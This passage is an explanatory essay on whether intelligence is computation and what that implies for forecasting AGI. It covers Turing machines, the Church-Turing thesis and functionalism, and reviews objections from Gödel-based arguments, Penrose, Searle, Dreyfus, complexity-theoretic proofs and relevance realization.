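# Intelligence as Computation and the Forecasting of AGI

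## What does it mean to say that intelligence is computation?

To say that intelligence is computation is to say that people reason, plan, recognise faces and follow conversations by turning inputs into outputs according to a definite procedure, which a suitable machine could also carry out. This view accounts for human intelligence without any non-computational or uniquely human ingredient. Its academic form, the computational theory of mind, is currently the main paradigm in cognitive science, according to *Computational Theory of Mind* (Colombo, 2026), though it still has many opponents.

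This view also underlies many forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do nearly all the cognitive tasks people can do. (Forecasters define AGI differently, so a date forecast under one definition may not apply to another.) If human intelligence is ordinary computation, people could in principle build a machine that matches it, but we can infer very little from the view alone about how soon they will.

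### Turing's machine

The standard definition of computation comes from the English mathematician Alan Turing. In 1936 he described an imaginary device with three parts: an endless paper tape divided into squares, a scanner that reads one square at a time, and a table of rules. At any moment the device is in one of a finite number of states. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, the table specifies which symbol to put on the square, which direction to move the scanner, and which state to enter next.

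The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* includes a small machine that adds. A row of n + 1 ones stands for the number n, so 3 is 1111 and 4 is 11111, with a single 0 between the two rows. The scanner starts on the leftmost 1, in state 1. This is the whole program:

| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (never happens) | write 0, move right, go to state 2 |
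| 2 | write 1, move right, go to state 3 | leave it, move right, stay in state 2 |
| 3 | leave it, move right, go to state 4 | leave it, move left, stay in state 3 |
| 4 | (never happens) | write 0, move right, stop |

To add 3 and 4, the machine erases the first 1, moves right to the 0 between the two rows, and changes it to a 1, which joins them. Then it moves back to the left end, erases one more 1 and stops. This takes twelve steps. The tape began with nine ones and now has eight, which is 7 in this notation. The same table adds any two whole numbers.

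No step requires understanding addition. Turing also proved that a single machine, the universal machine, can do the work of any other Turing machine if someone writes the other machine's rules on its tape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* points out that an ordinary computer can do the same until its memory runs out. The definition covers all software, including the artificial neural networks behind current AI. Those networks run on arithmetic, which a Turing machine can do, even though they contain no legible rules about grammar or chess.

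Turing machines cannot solve some well-defined problems. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will eventually stop or run forever.

### What the Church-Turing thesis covers

An appealing shortcut to the deflationary view is to argue that Turing machines can compute anything computable and the brain is a physical thing that works in a regular way, so a Turing machine can do whatever the brain does. The philosopher John Searle, an opponent of the computational theory, argued in 1992 that a computer simulation of the brain was possible and that this followed "trivially" from the Church-Turing thesis.

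The Church-Turing thesis, which Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church each put forward in the 1930s, is that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), an effective method consists of finitely many exact instructions and produces its result in finitely many steps. A person with only paper and pencil could carry it out, in principle, without any insight or ingenuity. Logicians have good reason to believe the thesis, since several very different attempts to define effective methods turned out to describe exactly the same functions. But Church and Turing were writing about human clerks who calculate by rote. Their arguments "go no way at all towards supporting" a conclusion about physical systems in general, so they don't show that a Turing machine can do everything a brain does.

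The conclusion that a computer can simulate a brain depends on a claim about physics. The physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram independently proposed such claims in 1985, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy combines them into the Deutsch-Wolfram thesis: a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. The thesis allows for limited accuracy because, as Deutsch pointed out, a machine with discrete symbols cannot perfectly reproduce continuous quantities.

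Nobody knows whether the Deutsch-Wolfram thesis is true. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that a system obeying the three-dimensional wave equation can start from a computable state and then violate the thesis. It is still unknown whether the required starting state can occur in nature. Other proposed exceptions include a computer that would use gravity's slowing of time to solve the halting problem.

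The deflationary view requires only part of this physical thesis to be true. A wave whose behavior no computer can calculate would be a problem for the view only if something similar happened in the brain and affected thought. Strictly, the view requires even less, because a computer could perform the brain's tasks in a different way, as chess programs do when they beat grandmasters without simulating neurons.

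The claim that human thought is computable is empirical, and logic alone will not establish it. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry called it an open question whether a finished neuroscience would need functions that no Turing machine can compute. A few thinkers, including the physicist Roger Penrose, argue that human thought goes beyond computation. Most work in cognitive science is based on the assumption that it does not.

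### The same process in different materials

Functionalism is the philosophical doctrine that what makes something a thought or a pain is the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. It opposes the view, which some people would hold, that a computer that reproduced everything the brain does would still not be intelligent because it was made of the wrong material.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates this with a simplified account of pain as the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, a desire to be rid of it, and wincing or moaning. In humans, some kind of nerve activity plays this role. If a silicon-based state plays it in a Martian, then on this account the Martian is in pain too. Philosophers call this multiple realizability, and programmers rely on a version of it whenever they move a program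 from one chip to another. Agüera y Arcas (2025), in an essay for the Long Now Foundation, gives a biological example, ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Cells make it by one pathway that uses oxygen and by another that does not, and either works for the rest of the body as long as the ATP arrives and toxic by-products do not build up.

People disagree about whether minds are like ATP in this respect. Colombo cites critics who doubt that different materials can support the same kinds of mental state. He also describes a worry that the computational theory is too easy to satisfy. If a wall or a bucket of water counts as computing something, then "the brain computes" is true but uninformative. One reply is to reserve the word "computation" for mechanisms whose parts work together to manipulate some physical property step by step. In the brain, that property might be the rate or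 timing of nerve impulses. Under this definition, the theory makes a substantial claim about brains that could turn out to be false.

Pain is a hard case for functionalism because of how it feels. Intelligence is an easier case if it means the ability to solve problems and achieve goals. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) reviews this account alongside other psychological ones. Searle remarked that a computer simulation of a storm leaves nobody wet. This gives some reason to doubt that a simulated mind would have experiences, but much less reason to doubt that it could solve problems, since a simulated mathematician could produce a real proof.

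Consciousness, meaning having any experiences at all, is therefore a separate question. The philosophers Susan Schneider and David Chalmers have imagined a silicon system that behaves exactly as a brain does but experiences nothing. Such a system would still count as AGI, because the definition concerns tasks. The two questions are still somewhat connected, because Pothos and Widdows list self-awareness, along with invention, complex inference and embodiment, as an ingredient of the highest human achievements, such as symphonies and scientific theories. If they are right, a machine without self-awareness should fail at some of those tasks, and forecasters could observe the failure without settling what the machine feels.

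### From Hobbes to Agüera y Arcas

The idea is much older than the computer. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote that reasoning is "nothing but reckoning", by which he meant adding and subtracting the consequences of the names people give to things. He also asked why a machine of springs and wheels should not have an artificial life. Hobbes had no theory of what reckoning could and could not achieve; Turing provided one in 1936. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts used Turing's notion to propose that networks of neurons carry out the computations that make up mental activity.

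In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" because he thought it absurd to settle it by surveying how people use the words. He asked instead whether a digital computer could answer questions well enough that an interrogator who could not see it would take it for a human, and he speculated that one could. Critics have disputed whether performing this well would show that a computer thinks. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued that certain possible machines would pass the test without anything close to real intelligence.

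In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam made the bolder claim that mental states are the states of a machine like Turing's, but with probabilities in its rule table. Block and Jerry Fodor objected that such a machine has finitely many states, while a person can have a potentially endless variety of thoughts. Later versions of the theory dropped the one-to-one match between mental states and machine states. Their proponents do not usually regard the mind as a programmable general-purpose computer, so the common objection that the brain is nothing like a laptop does not apply to their view.

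The fullest recent statement of this view is *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), by the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas. He opens the book by saying that few mainstream authors claim AI is "real" intelligence, but that he does. *Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?*, a Los Angeles Review of Books interview that quotes this opening, describes his thesis as the claim that computation is the substrate of intelligence. In his view, Turing's test follows from the theory of the universal machine. A universal machine with the right description on its tape computes the same sequence as the machine it imitates, so if intelligence is a matter of function, a perfect imitation of intelligence is real intelligence.

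Agüera y Arcas extends the claim to all life, using an argument from the mathematician John von Neumann. An organism that builds copies of itself needs a tape of instructions, a constructor that reads the tape, and a way to copy the tape. The tape must include the plans for the constructor. Von Neumann worked this out before anyone knew the structure of DNA. In cells, DNA is the tape, and the constructors are ribosomes, which build proteins. Agüera y Arcas concludes that life is inherently computational and that the functions of living things are computable functions in Turing's sense.

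The argument about reproduction is good, but its conclusion goes further than the argument supports. The fact that cells read a tape does not establish that everything a neuron does is computable, or show how much of a neuron's detail a computer would have to reproduce. Agüera y Arcas also holds that consciousness is functional, a product of creatures modelling one another and then themselves, but the deflationary view about intelligence does not depend on this claim.

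### Possibility, affordability, discoverability

Between "intelligence is computation" and "AGI will arrive by such a year" lie three claims that people often run together.

The possibility claim is that some computer could perform every cognitive task a human brain performs. The affordability claim is that people can build and pay for machines that can do the necessary computation. The discoverability claim is that researchers can find the necessary algorithms, either themselves or through training at scale, without first understanding the brain.

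A person can consistently believe that a computer could in principle be intelligent and that building such a computer would be impractical. A neuroscientist might grant that a computer could simulate a brain, but think the simulation would have to track every synapse molecule by molecule, on a machine no economy could pay for. Even a simple procedure can be impractical to run. For example, you can test whether a logical formula is true in all circumstances by checking every combination of true and false for its variables. With 100 variables there are 2<sup>100</sup> combinations, about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>, and a machine that checked 10<sup>18</sup> a second would need some 40,000 years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some computable functions would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide.

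The Extended Church-Turing thesis is about efficiency. In one version, if any device can do a job in a given number of steps, a Turing machine can do it in that number raised to some fixed power. Quantum computers may be a counterexample. Even if the thesis holds, it allows a large slowdown. With a power of three, a job of a million steps could take a Turing machine 10<sup>18</sup>.

Deutsch, the physicist named in the Deutsch-Wolfram thesis, accepts possibility and rejects discoverability. According to Agüera y Arcas, Deutsch holds that brains are computational, but that the human brain evolved a universal capacity for reasoning that nobody understands, and that nobody will be able to program a truly creative AI without a theory of how this capacity works. On this view the obstacle is missing knowledge, so someone who agrees with Deutsch could also accept affordability and grant that today's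 data centres are already big enough. Agüera y Arcas replies that the position will become tenuous once AI adds to human knowledge in ways that are hard to deny, and in 2025 he thought AI was rapidly approaching that point.

Only affordability and discoverability help forecasters estimate when AGI will arrive. The possibility claim, if true, was just as true in 1651, when the most advanced computing machines were made of gears. Anyone who rejects it should predict that AGI will never come, but accepting it only rules out that answer and by itself gives no reason to prefer 2030 to 2300. Costs and methods, by contrast, change from year to year, and forecasters can measure some of the change.

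### FLOP, training and forecasts

The usual unit for the amount of computation is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs per second, so it measures speed rather than total computation. A machine that runs at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s for 100 days performs about 8.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

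Most of the figures in AI forecasting concern training. A neural network is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers, often many billions of them, which start out more or less random. To train a language model, engineers feed it a stretch of text and have it assign probabilities to the next word. They compare those probabilities with the word that came next, then use calculus to adjust each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this on an enormous quantity of text. The total number of operations this takes is the model's training compute.

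Engineers choose the form of the network, the data and the measure of error, but the rules the finished network follows come from training, and the engineers often cannot say what those rules are. Training is the main reason to take the discoverability claim seriously, because it uses large amounts of arithmetic to search for an algorithm when there is no theory to supply one. Agüera y Arcas (2025) writes in *What is Intelligence?* that nobody expected training a model only to predict the next word to yield real AI, and dates the surprise to 2021 and LaMDA, an early large language model.

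Forecasters usually spread the probability of AGI over many years and report a few points from that distribution. If someone gives a 10% chance of AGI by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2080, the median is 2040, meaning AGI is as likely as not to arrive by then. The most likely single year could easily be earlier, such as 2033, because the later half of the probability is spread thinly over many decades. "Most likely 2033" and "median 2040" can therefore describe the same opinion, and readers who compare one person's most likely year with another's median may see a disagreement that doesn't exist. The gap between the 10% and 90% points, fifty years in this example, shows how unsure the forecaster is.

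Doubt about whether AGI is possible lowers every probability in such a forecast by the same proportion. Suppose the figures above assume that AGI is possible, and the forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that it is not. Each figure then falls by a tenth, to 9% by 2030, 45% by 2040 and 81% by 2080. The median moves somewhat later, and the cumulative probability can never rise above 90%, because the other 10% is the probability that AGI never arrives. The relative odds of AGI arriving in one year rather than another do not change.

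## Could thinking involve something no computer can do?

The 10% chance of "never" in that example was invented. To replace it with a real estimate, a forecaster has to judge the arguments from philosophers, mathematicians and biologists that human thinking involves something no computer can do. Several of these arguments don't count against the possibility claim, because they concern consciousness, one style of programming, or the difficulty of finding the right program.

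### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

A formal system is a list of axioms with exact rules for deriving further statements from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statement of arithmetic unproved.

Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, which turns claims about proofs into claims about numbers. He used this code to build an arithmetical sentence, G, that amounts to "this system has no proof of G". If the system did prove G, it could check that proof by arithmetic and derive "there is a proof of G", which contradicts G. A consistent system therefore has no proof of G, which is what G states, so G is true.

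The Oxford philosopher John Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used this theorem to argue that the mind is not a machine. His argument runs as follows:

1. A computer that produces truths of arithmetic has a finite number of kinds of operation and built-in assumptions, so its workings correspond to some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence, which the computer can never produce.
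3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
4. The person can therefore do something the computer cannot, and so is not that computer.
5. The same reasoning works against any computer anyone proposes, so the mind is not a computer at all.

The obvious repair is to add the missing sentence to the computer's axioms. Lucas rightly replies that this makes a different computer with a new Gödel sentence. Adding a routine that generates such sentences endlessly doesn't help either, because the computer with the routine is still a definite machine. Turing had objected that beating one machine at a time is a petty triumph. Lucas answers, also correctly, that he only wants to show that minds and machines differ, and one difference is enough for that.

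The argument fails at the claim that a person can see that the Gödel sentence is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that the sentence is true if the system is consistent, and the system can prove this too. To conclude that the sentence is true, the person must also know that the system is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency, so the person has an advantage only if she can know it is consistent in some way the machine cannot. If she is herself the machine in question, she must know that her own reasoning is consistent.

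Lucas admits that there is "no absolute proof" of consistency here. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* says Hilary Putnam raised the objection with him in conversation before the paper was published. According to *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019), Gödel and later Putnam had also criticised an earlier argument of this kind by Ernest Nagel and James Newman.

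People do contradict themselves. Lucas says that these are mistakes, which people correct when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything, because in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction. But a contradiction can go unnoticed for years. Gottlob Frege, a very careful logician, built much of his life's work on axioms that Bertrand Russell showed in 1902 to be contradictory. Until then, Frege did not assert that 2 + 2 = 5, even though his axioms implied it. There are also "paraconsistent" logics, in which a contradiction does not imply everything, and a mind might work by one of them.

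Lucas later restated the argument as a dilemma, which *The Mechanist's Challenge* quotes. If the person proposing a machine as a model of the mind cannot vouch for its consistency, the model is not worth considering. If he does vouch for it, then everyone knows that the machine's Gödel sentence is true, and the machine cannot prove it. But this compares a person's fallible judgement with a machine's strict proofs. An engineer could vouch for the machine's consistency only on evidence, such as its having run for years without a contradiction. A machine could weigh the same evidence and conclude, with the same confidence, that the sentence is probably true.

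A machine need not rely only on strict proofs. The logician Hartley Rogers suggested one that would adopt unproved statements provisionally and drop any that led to a contradiction. *Goedel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2021) argues similarly that mathematicians choose their assumptions by a fallible process before they prove anything, and finds no reason why a machine could not do the same. Lucas objects that rules for adopting statements are still rules, so Gödel's method applies again. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) gives him some support by extending Gödel's theorem to machines that revise their output. So if human reasoning is computable, there is an absolute limit to what it can establish. Someone who thinks people are machines can accept this limit. Gödel himself concluded only that either the mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical questions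 people can never settle.

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out another gap in Lucas's argument in 1967. To write down a machine's Gödel sentence you need its full specification, and the specification of a human mind might be too complicated for any human to grasp. You could be a machine without ever being able to find out which one. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help him. C. H. Whiteley had already raised a different objection in 1962, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but that doesn't suggest they have a faculty he lacks.

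The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument*, on the essay site Reducing Suffering, quotes a summary of his later version, which goes as follows. Suppose that a formal system F captures my reasoning. I know that I am sound, meaning that I prove only truths, so F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ cannot prove that sentence, even though, if F captures my reasoning, I am reasoning with F′. So F cannot capture my reasoning.

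The doubtful premise is "I know that I am sound". David Chalmers argued in 1995 that this premise leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the reasoner is a machine. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) quotes Penrose's own conclusion that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound" method to find mathematical truth. The same could be true of a computer, which might use an unsound method that works nearly all the time, or a sound one that nobody can know to be sound.

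*On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem* (Krajewski, 2020) proves general theorems that imply Lucas's own arithmetic is inconsistent. It concludes, as Gödel and other leading logicians did, that the incompleteness theorems alone don't show the mind to be non-mechanical. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) disputes even the claim that a machine can't verify its own consistency. The standard formal system for whole numbers cannot prove the sentence Gödel used to express its consistency, but it can verify that its actual derivations are free of contradiction, which on this account is what the mathematician David Hilbert originally wanted. Lucas could still point to the Gödel sentence, which remains unprovable, but it would no longer show that the machine can't verify its own reliability.

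Even if Lucas were right, the limit he describes would matter little for AGI. He grants that people could build a machine to imitate any given piece of mind-like behaviour, but not every piece at once, and he calls what it would miss "a rather niggling, even trivial, question". AGI has to do nearly all the cognitive tasks people can do, and people rarely, if ever, need to assert the Gödel sentence of their own brain. Despite incompleteness, AI systems have proved theorems that had been open for decades.

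### Penrose's quantum brain

Since Penrose accepted the Gödel argument, he needed something in the brain that no computer could simulate. Ordinary quantum mechanics was not enough, because a Turing machine can simulate a quantum computer, although very slowly. Penrose looked instead to physics that nobody has yet worked out. In quantum mechanics a particle can be in a superposition, which loosely means it is in two arrangements at once. He proposed that gravity makes large superpositions collapse into a single arrangement, and that no computation can reproduce the way they collapse. He and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this happens in microtubules, the protein tubes that help cells keep their shape, and that the collapses are moments of consciousness.

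A superposition lasts only while its surroundings don't disturb it. In a warm, wet brain, ions and water molecules disturb it almost at once, a process called decoherence. In 2000, the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that this would take about 10<sup>-20</sup> seconds for a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing, and about 10<sup>-13</sup> seconds for a superposition in a microtubule. The events that matter for thinking, such as nerve impulses, take between 10<sup>-3</sup> and 10<sup>-1</sup> seconds. Even the longer-lived superposition would last only one ten-billionth as long as the quickest of these events.

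Hameroff and two colleagues replied in 2002 that Tegmark had modelled a different superposition from the one in their theory. They calculated that theirs would last 10<sup>-5</sup> to 10<sup>-4</sup> seconds. That closes most of the gap, but Hameroff and Penrose want superpositions to last around 25 milliseconds, at least 250 times longer. To cover the rest, they proposed further mechanisms that would shield the microtubules.

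The disagreement over these numbers matters less than it might seem. If quantum states in the brain did last long enough to be useful, the brain would be some sort of quantum computer. Simulating it on ordinary chips might then take an impractical amount of computing power, which would weaken the affordability claim, but the brain would still be a computer. The possibility claim is in danger only if the collapse is non-computable, and Penrose's main reason for believing this is the Gödel argument.

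### The Chinese Room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man follows the book's rules to identify the characters by their shapes and copy out other characters in reply, then passes these back. The rules are so good that the people outside think a native speaker wrote the answers.

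The man understands none of this conversation, even though he manipulates symbols according to their shape, which is all a computer does when it runs a program. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. In the terms of *The Embodied Hijack*, competence with the form of symbols (syntax) does not amount to a grasp of their meaning (semantics).

The usual reply is that the man is only one component, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system of man, book and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Defenders of the reply say there would then be two minds in one head. Philosophers have been arguing about this for more than forty years.

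Forecasters do not need to wait for philosophers to agree about Searle's Chinese room. Searle assumes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's and asks what they prove, so his story cannot show that a machine would be unable to produce them. Gauvrit, Zenil and Tegnér (2015), in *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition*, also read Searle as separating consciousness from intelligent behaviour. Someone can accept his argument and still expect machines to take over most office work by 2035. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* notes that a machine without consciousness could still reproduce complex behaviour, even if Penrose is right that consciousness is non-computable.

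A critic may argue that a machine without understanding will eventually make mistakes that show it doesn't understand. This hypothesis is reasonable and testable, but it needs support from outside Searle's story, which contains no such mistakes.

Searle left the contents of the rule book vague, and our intuitions about the room depend on them. Gauvrit and colleagues consider the crudest possible book, a table that lists a reply to every conversation. The table is finite, so in principle it would pass Turing's test. But a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>80</sup> different strings of twenty words, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe, and a real conversation is much longer. People converse with a brain that weighs less than 1.5 kilograms, so the brain must use a far more compact method. Gauvrit and colleagues identify this method as compression, which means finding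 short rules that cover a huge number of cases. Any book that fitted in a room would also need such rules, so imagining a man leafing through pages is a poor guide to what the system could or could not understand.

### Dreyfus and the skills nobody can write down

Hubert Dreyfus, another American philosopher, did predict that machines would perform badly. In the 1960s and 1970s most AI researchers wrote programs that stored facts about the world and applied explicit rules to them. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus argued that human skill does not depend on applying such rules. A learner driver may follow a rule such as "change gear at 20 miles an hour", but an experienced driver changes gear by feel, allowing for the hill, the load and the sound of the engine, and could not write down a rule that covers it all. Adding more rules doesn't solve the problem, because someone has to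 judge when each rule applies, and a rule for that judgement would need another rule for when to apply it. Dreyfus concluded that no set of explicit rules would ever produce ordinary human competence.

He was largely right about the programs he criticized. In the 1980s companies spent heavily on "expert systems", which engineers built by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into rules. Many worked in a narrow field but failed abruptly outside it.

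But the conclusion doesn't extend to all computers. A neural network trained to recognise faces follows a definite procedure, yet its designers can't state its rule for identifying one, just as the driver can't state his rule for changing gear. So people's inability to state the rules behind their skills shows that asking them for the rules is a bad way to build AI, but not that the brain isn't computing.

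In the introduction to a new edition of his book in 1992, Dreyfus revised his objection to cover neural networks. Any set of examples is compatible with many generalisations. A network will generalise in a way that seems sensible to us only if it classes the same things as similar as we do, and Dreyfus suspected that this would require a human-like body and human needs.

His point about generalisation still holds. To go beyond its examples, a learner needs a built-in preference for some generalisations over others, which researchers call its inductive bias. The suspicion about bodies now looks much weaker. Language models have no body and no needs, and they generalise sensibly across a very wide range of subjects, though they also make some mistakes that no person would. The suspicion may be more accurate for physical skills, where text is not much help.

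### Is human-like AI too hard to find by learning?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offer what they call a proof that machine learning cannot produce human-like AI in any realistic amount of time. They accept that human thinking is computation and therefore that a suitable program exists, though they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle. Their argument is against the discoverability claim.

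"Intractable" has a technical meaning here. Let *n* be the size of a problem, such as the number of binary digits needed to describe it. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some procedure can solve it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*<sup>3</sup>, and intractable otherwise. A problem is intractable, for example, if solving it takes a time that grows like 2<sup>*n*</sup>. When *n* doubles from 30 to 60, *n*<sup>3</sup> grows eightfold, while 2<sup>*n*</sup> grows about a billionfold. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that learning to be human-like is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in a large class for which most computer scientists believe no fast general method exists.

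Their learning problem, AI-by-Learning, features an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia. She can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution D, and each sample pairs a situation *s* with something a human might do in it. The samples contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

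Pr[A(*s*) ∈ B<sub>*s*</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>*s*</sub>| / |B| + ε(*n*)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours and B<sub>*s*</sub> is the set of human-like behaviours in situation *s*. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 are human-like, a program that picks at random is right 1% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's program only has to beat that by a margin ε(*n*), which may shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than one over a fixed power of *n*. She may even fail on most attempts, as long as her chance of success also shrinks no faster than one over a fixed power of *n*.

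The proof shows that a fast solution to this problem would also solve a puzzle already known to be intractable. In the puzzle, Perfect-vs-Chance, you get samples that each consist of a string of digits and a single answer, 0 or 1. You are also promised that either some short, efficient program always gives the right answer, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. You have to determine which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this puzzle is NP-hard.

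Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. You could give it the samples from the puzzle, test the program it produced on fresh samples, repeat this a reasonable number of times, and keep the best program. You could then tell whether a perfect program exists by checking whether the best one clearly beats a coin toss. This would solve the puzzle quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result under the standard assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast solution. So Dr. Ingenia has no fast learning method. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that differs from people in an enormous number of situations, however impressive it looks.

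Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the flaw in the proof. Dr. Ingenia's method had to work on human behaviour, but the samples in the puzzle can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that learns well from people might fail on them. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn from *every* source of data, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

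Human behaviour is much more regular than an arbitrary source. Chess players follow the rules of chess, and people mostly write grammatical sentences. A cryptographic hash function might be too hard for any learner to predict, because engineers design its output to look random, but nobody has shown that human behaviour is like that. Concluding that human behaviour is too hard to learn because arbitrary sources are too hard is like declaring one particular sudoku too hard to solve because solving sudokus of every size is intractable.

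Guerzhoy also shows that the same argument would rule out tasks machines can already learn. Every step still works if "human behaviour" is replaced with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection of pictures. Learning to label those photographs would then be intractable, but a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. The argument would also "prove" that no machine can learn to tell bright images from dark ones. The 2012 network succeeded partly because its design gave it an inductive bias that suited pictures, and a real proof would have to show that no inductive bias suits human behaviour.

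One might repair the proof by arguing that the record of human behaviour may include some unlearnable parts, since people can carry out almost any algorithm with pencil and paper. Guerzhoy doubts that this would help much. The algorithm becomes easier to learn if the data include the written steps, and the problem becomes artificial if they don't, like predicting the output of someone who is encrypting messages with a secret key. It also isn't clear that failing on such cases would matter. Guerzhoy argues only that nobody has shown human-like AI to be unlearnable, and does not claim to have shown that it is learnable.

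Another problem for van Rooij and colleagues is that they set a very low bar, which Dr. Ingenia has already cleared for one part of human behaviour. Given a page of text, language models do far better than chance at choosing a next word that a person might plausibly have written. Van Rooij and colleagues say that rigorous tests expose the likeness as superficial. Such tests do find plenty of differences, but a system can differ from people in many ways and still do much better than chance, which is all that the theorem rules out. In any case, NP-hardness describes how difficulty grows as problems get larger, not how much computing a particular case needs.

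### Knowing what is relevant

In *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), the biologist Johannes Jaeger and four co-authors give Dreyfus's worry about similarity a much broader form. They argue that every organism, even a bacterium, can pick out what matters in its surroundings, and that no algorithm can fully capture this ability.

The argument starts from a distinction between small and large worlds. An algorithm works in a small world, where a programmer has fixed in advance what can count as an input, an action or a solution. An organism lives in a large world with an indefinite number of features, almost all of them irrelevant to what it is doing, so it has to decide which features to consider before it can solve any problem.

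Jaeger and colleagues give several reasons why this selection can't itself be an algorithm. Nobody can list in advance all the features that might matter, and the relevant features in different situations have nothing in common that a program could look for. A program searching for them would first need to know where to search, which is another problem of relevance, so the regress never ends. They argue that organisms can still pick out what is relevant because an organism constantly rebuilds itself and will die if it stops, so some things are good or bad *for it*, whereas a machine has only the goals that people give it. In an earlier paper, *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023), Jaeger argued that more data, better methods of inference and better hardware will not solve the problem for AI.

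The regress at the heart of this argument has a fairly simple answer. It continues forever only if every act of selection requires an earlier decision about what to select from. A bacterium makes no such decision. It responds to sugar because it has receptors for sugar, and it has those receptors because its ancestors did better with them. Jaeger and colleagues concede that evolution may have settled which features of its surroundings an organism treats as good or bad. Training can do the same for a neural network by adjusting which parts of the input affect the output, without anyone having to list the relevant features beforehand. Whether training does this well enough for a network to cope with unfamiliar situations is a serious question that experiments will have to answer.

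Jaeger and colleagues also concede that relevance realization, their name for the process, requires no new forces or laws of physics, and that algorithms can mimic it, though not capture it "in its entirety". If the physics is ordinary, a detailed enough simulation of an organism in its environment should respond to the same things the organism does, by calculating what happens next at each moment. They would call this mimicry, since the simulation would have no stake in the outcome. For forecasting purposes, good enough mimicry counts as AGI. Jaeger and colleagues deny that mimicry can ever be complete, but they don't identify a cognitive task on which the missing part would make a difference.

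*Closing the Loop* (2024) gives a different reply, faulting Jaeger and colleagues for considering only Turing machines and conventional computer designs and ignoring "unconventional computation". This reply does little to support the deflationary view, because it describes biological adaptation as "hypercomputational", meaning beyond what Turing machines can do, and the deflationary view has to deny that.

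Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, draw an even stronger conclusion, that AGI is mathematically impossible. They argue that human beings are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture, with or without computers, and that intelligence has to operate in open-ended, non-ergodic surroundings. In a non-ergodic process, even a very long record of the past may be a poor guide to the future, because the process keeps entering new conditions. Stock markets and wars are plausible examples. Landgrebe and Smith also reject the thesis that a computer can simulate every physical system, but the possibility claim does not depend on so general a thesis.

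They may well be right that nobody will ever write down an accurate mathematical model of a person or an economy. But their argument also depends on the premise that a machine must have such a model to act intelligently, and human beings are evidence against that. People trade shares and fight wars in the same non-ergodic world, using a few decades' experience and no accurate model of it.

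## Does human intelligence differ in kind from other intelligence?

If human thought is computation, it could still be a special sort of computation. Other animals' brains presumably compute too, but no other animal has written a symphony or worked out the age of the universe. Charles Darwin thought human and animal minds differ in degree, meaning that people have more of what other animals have. Others think they differ in kind, meaning that human brains do something other brains don't.

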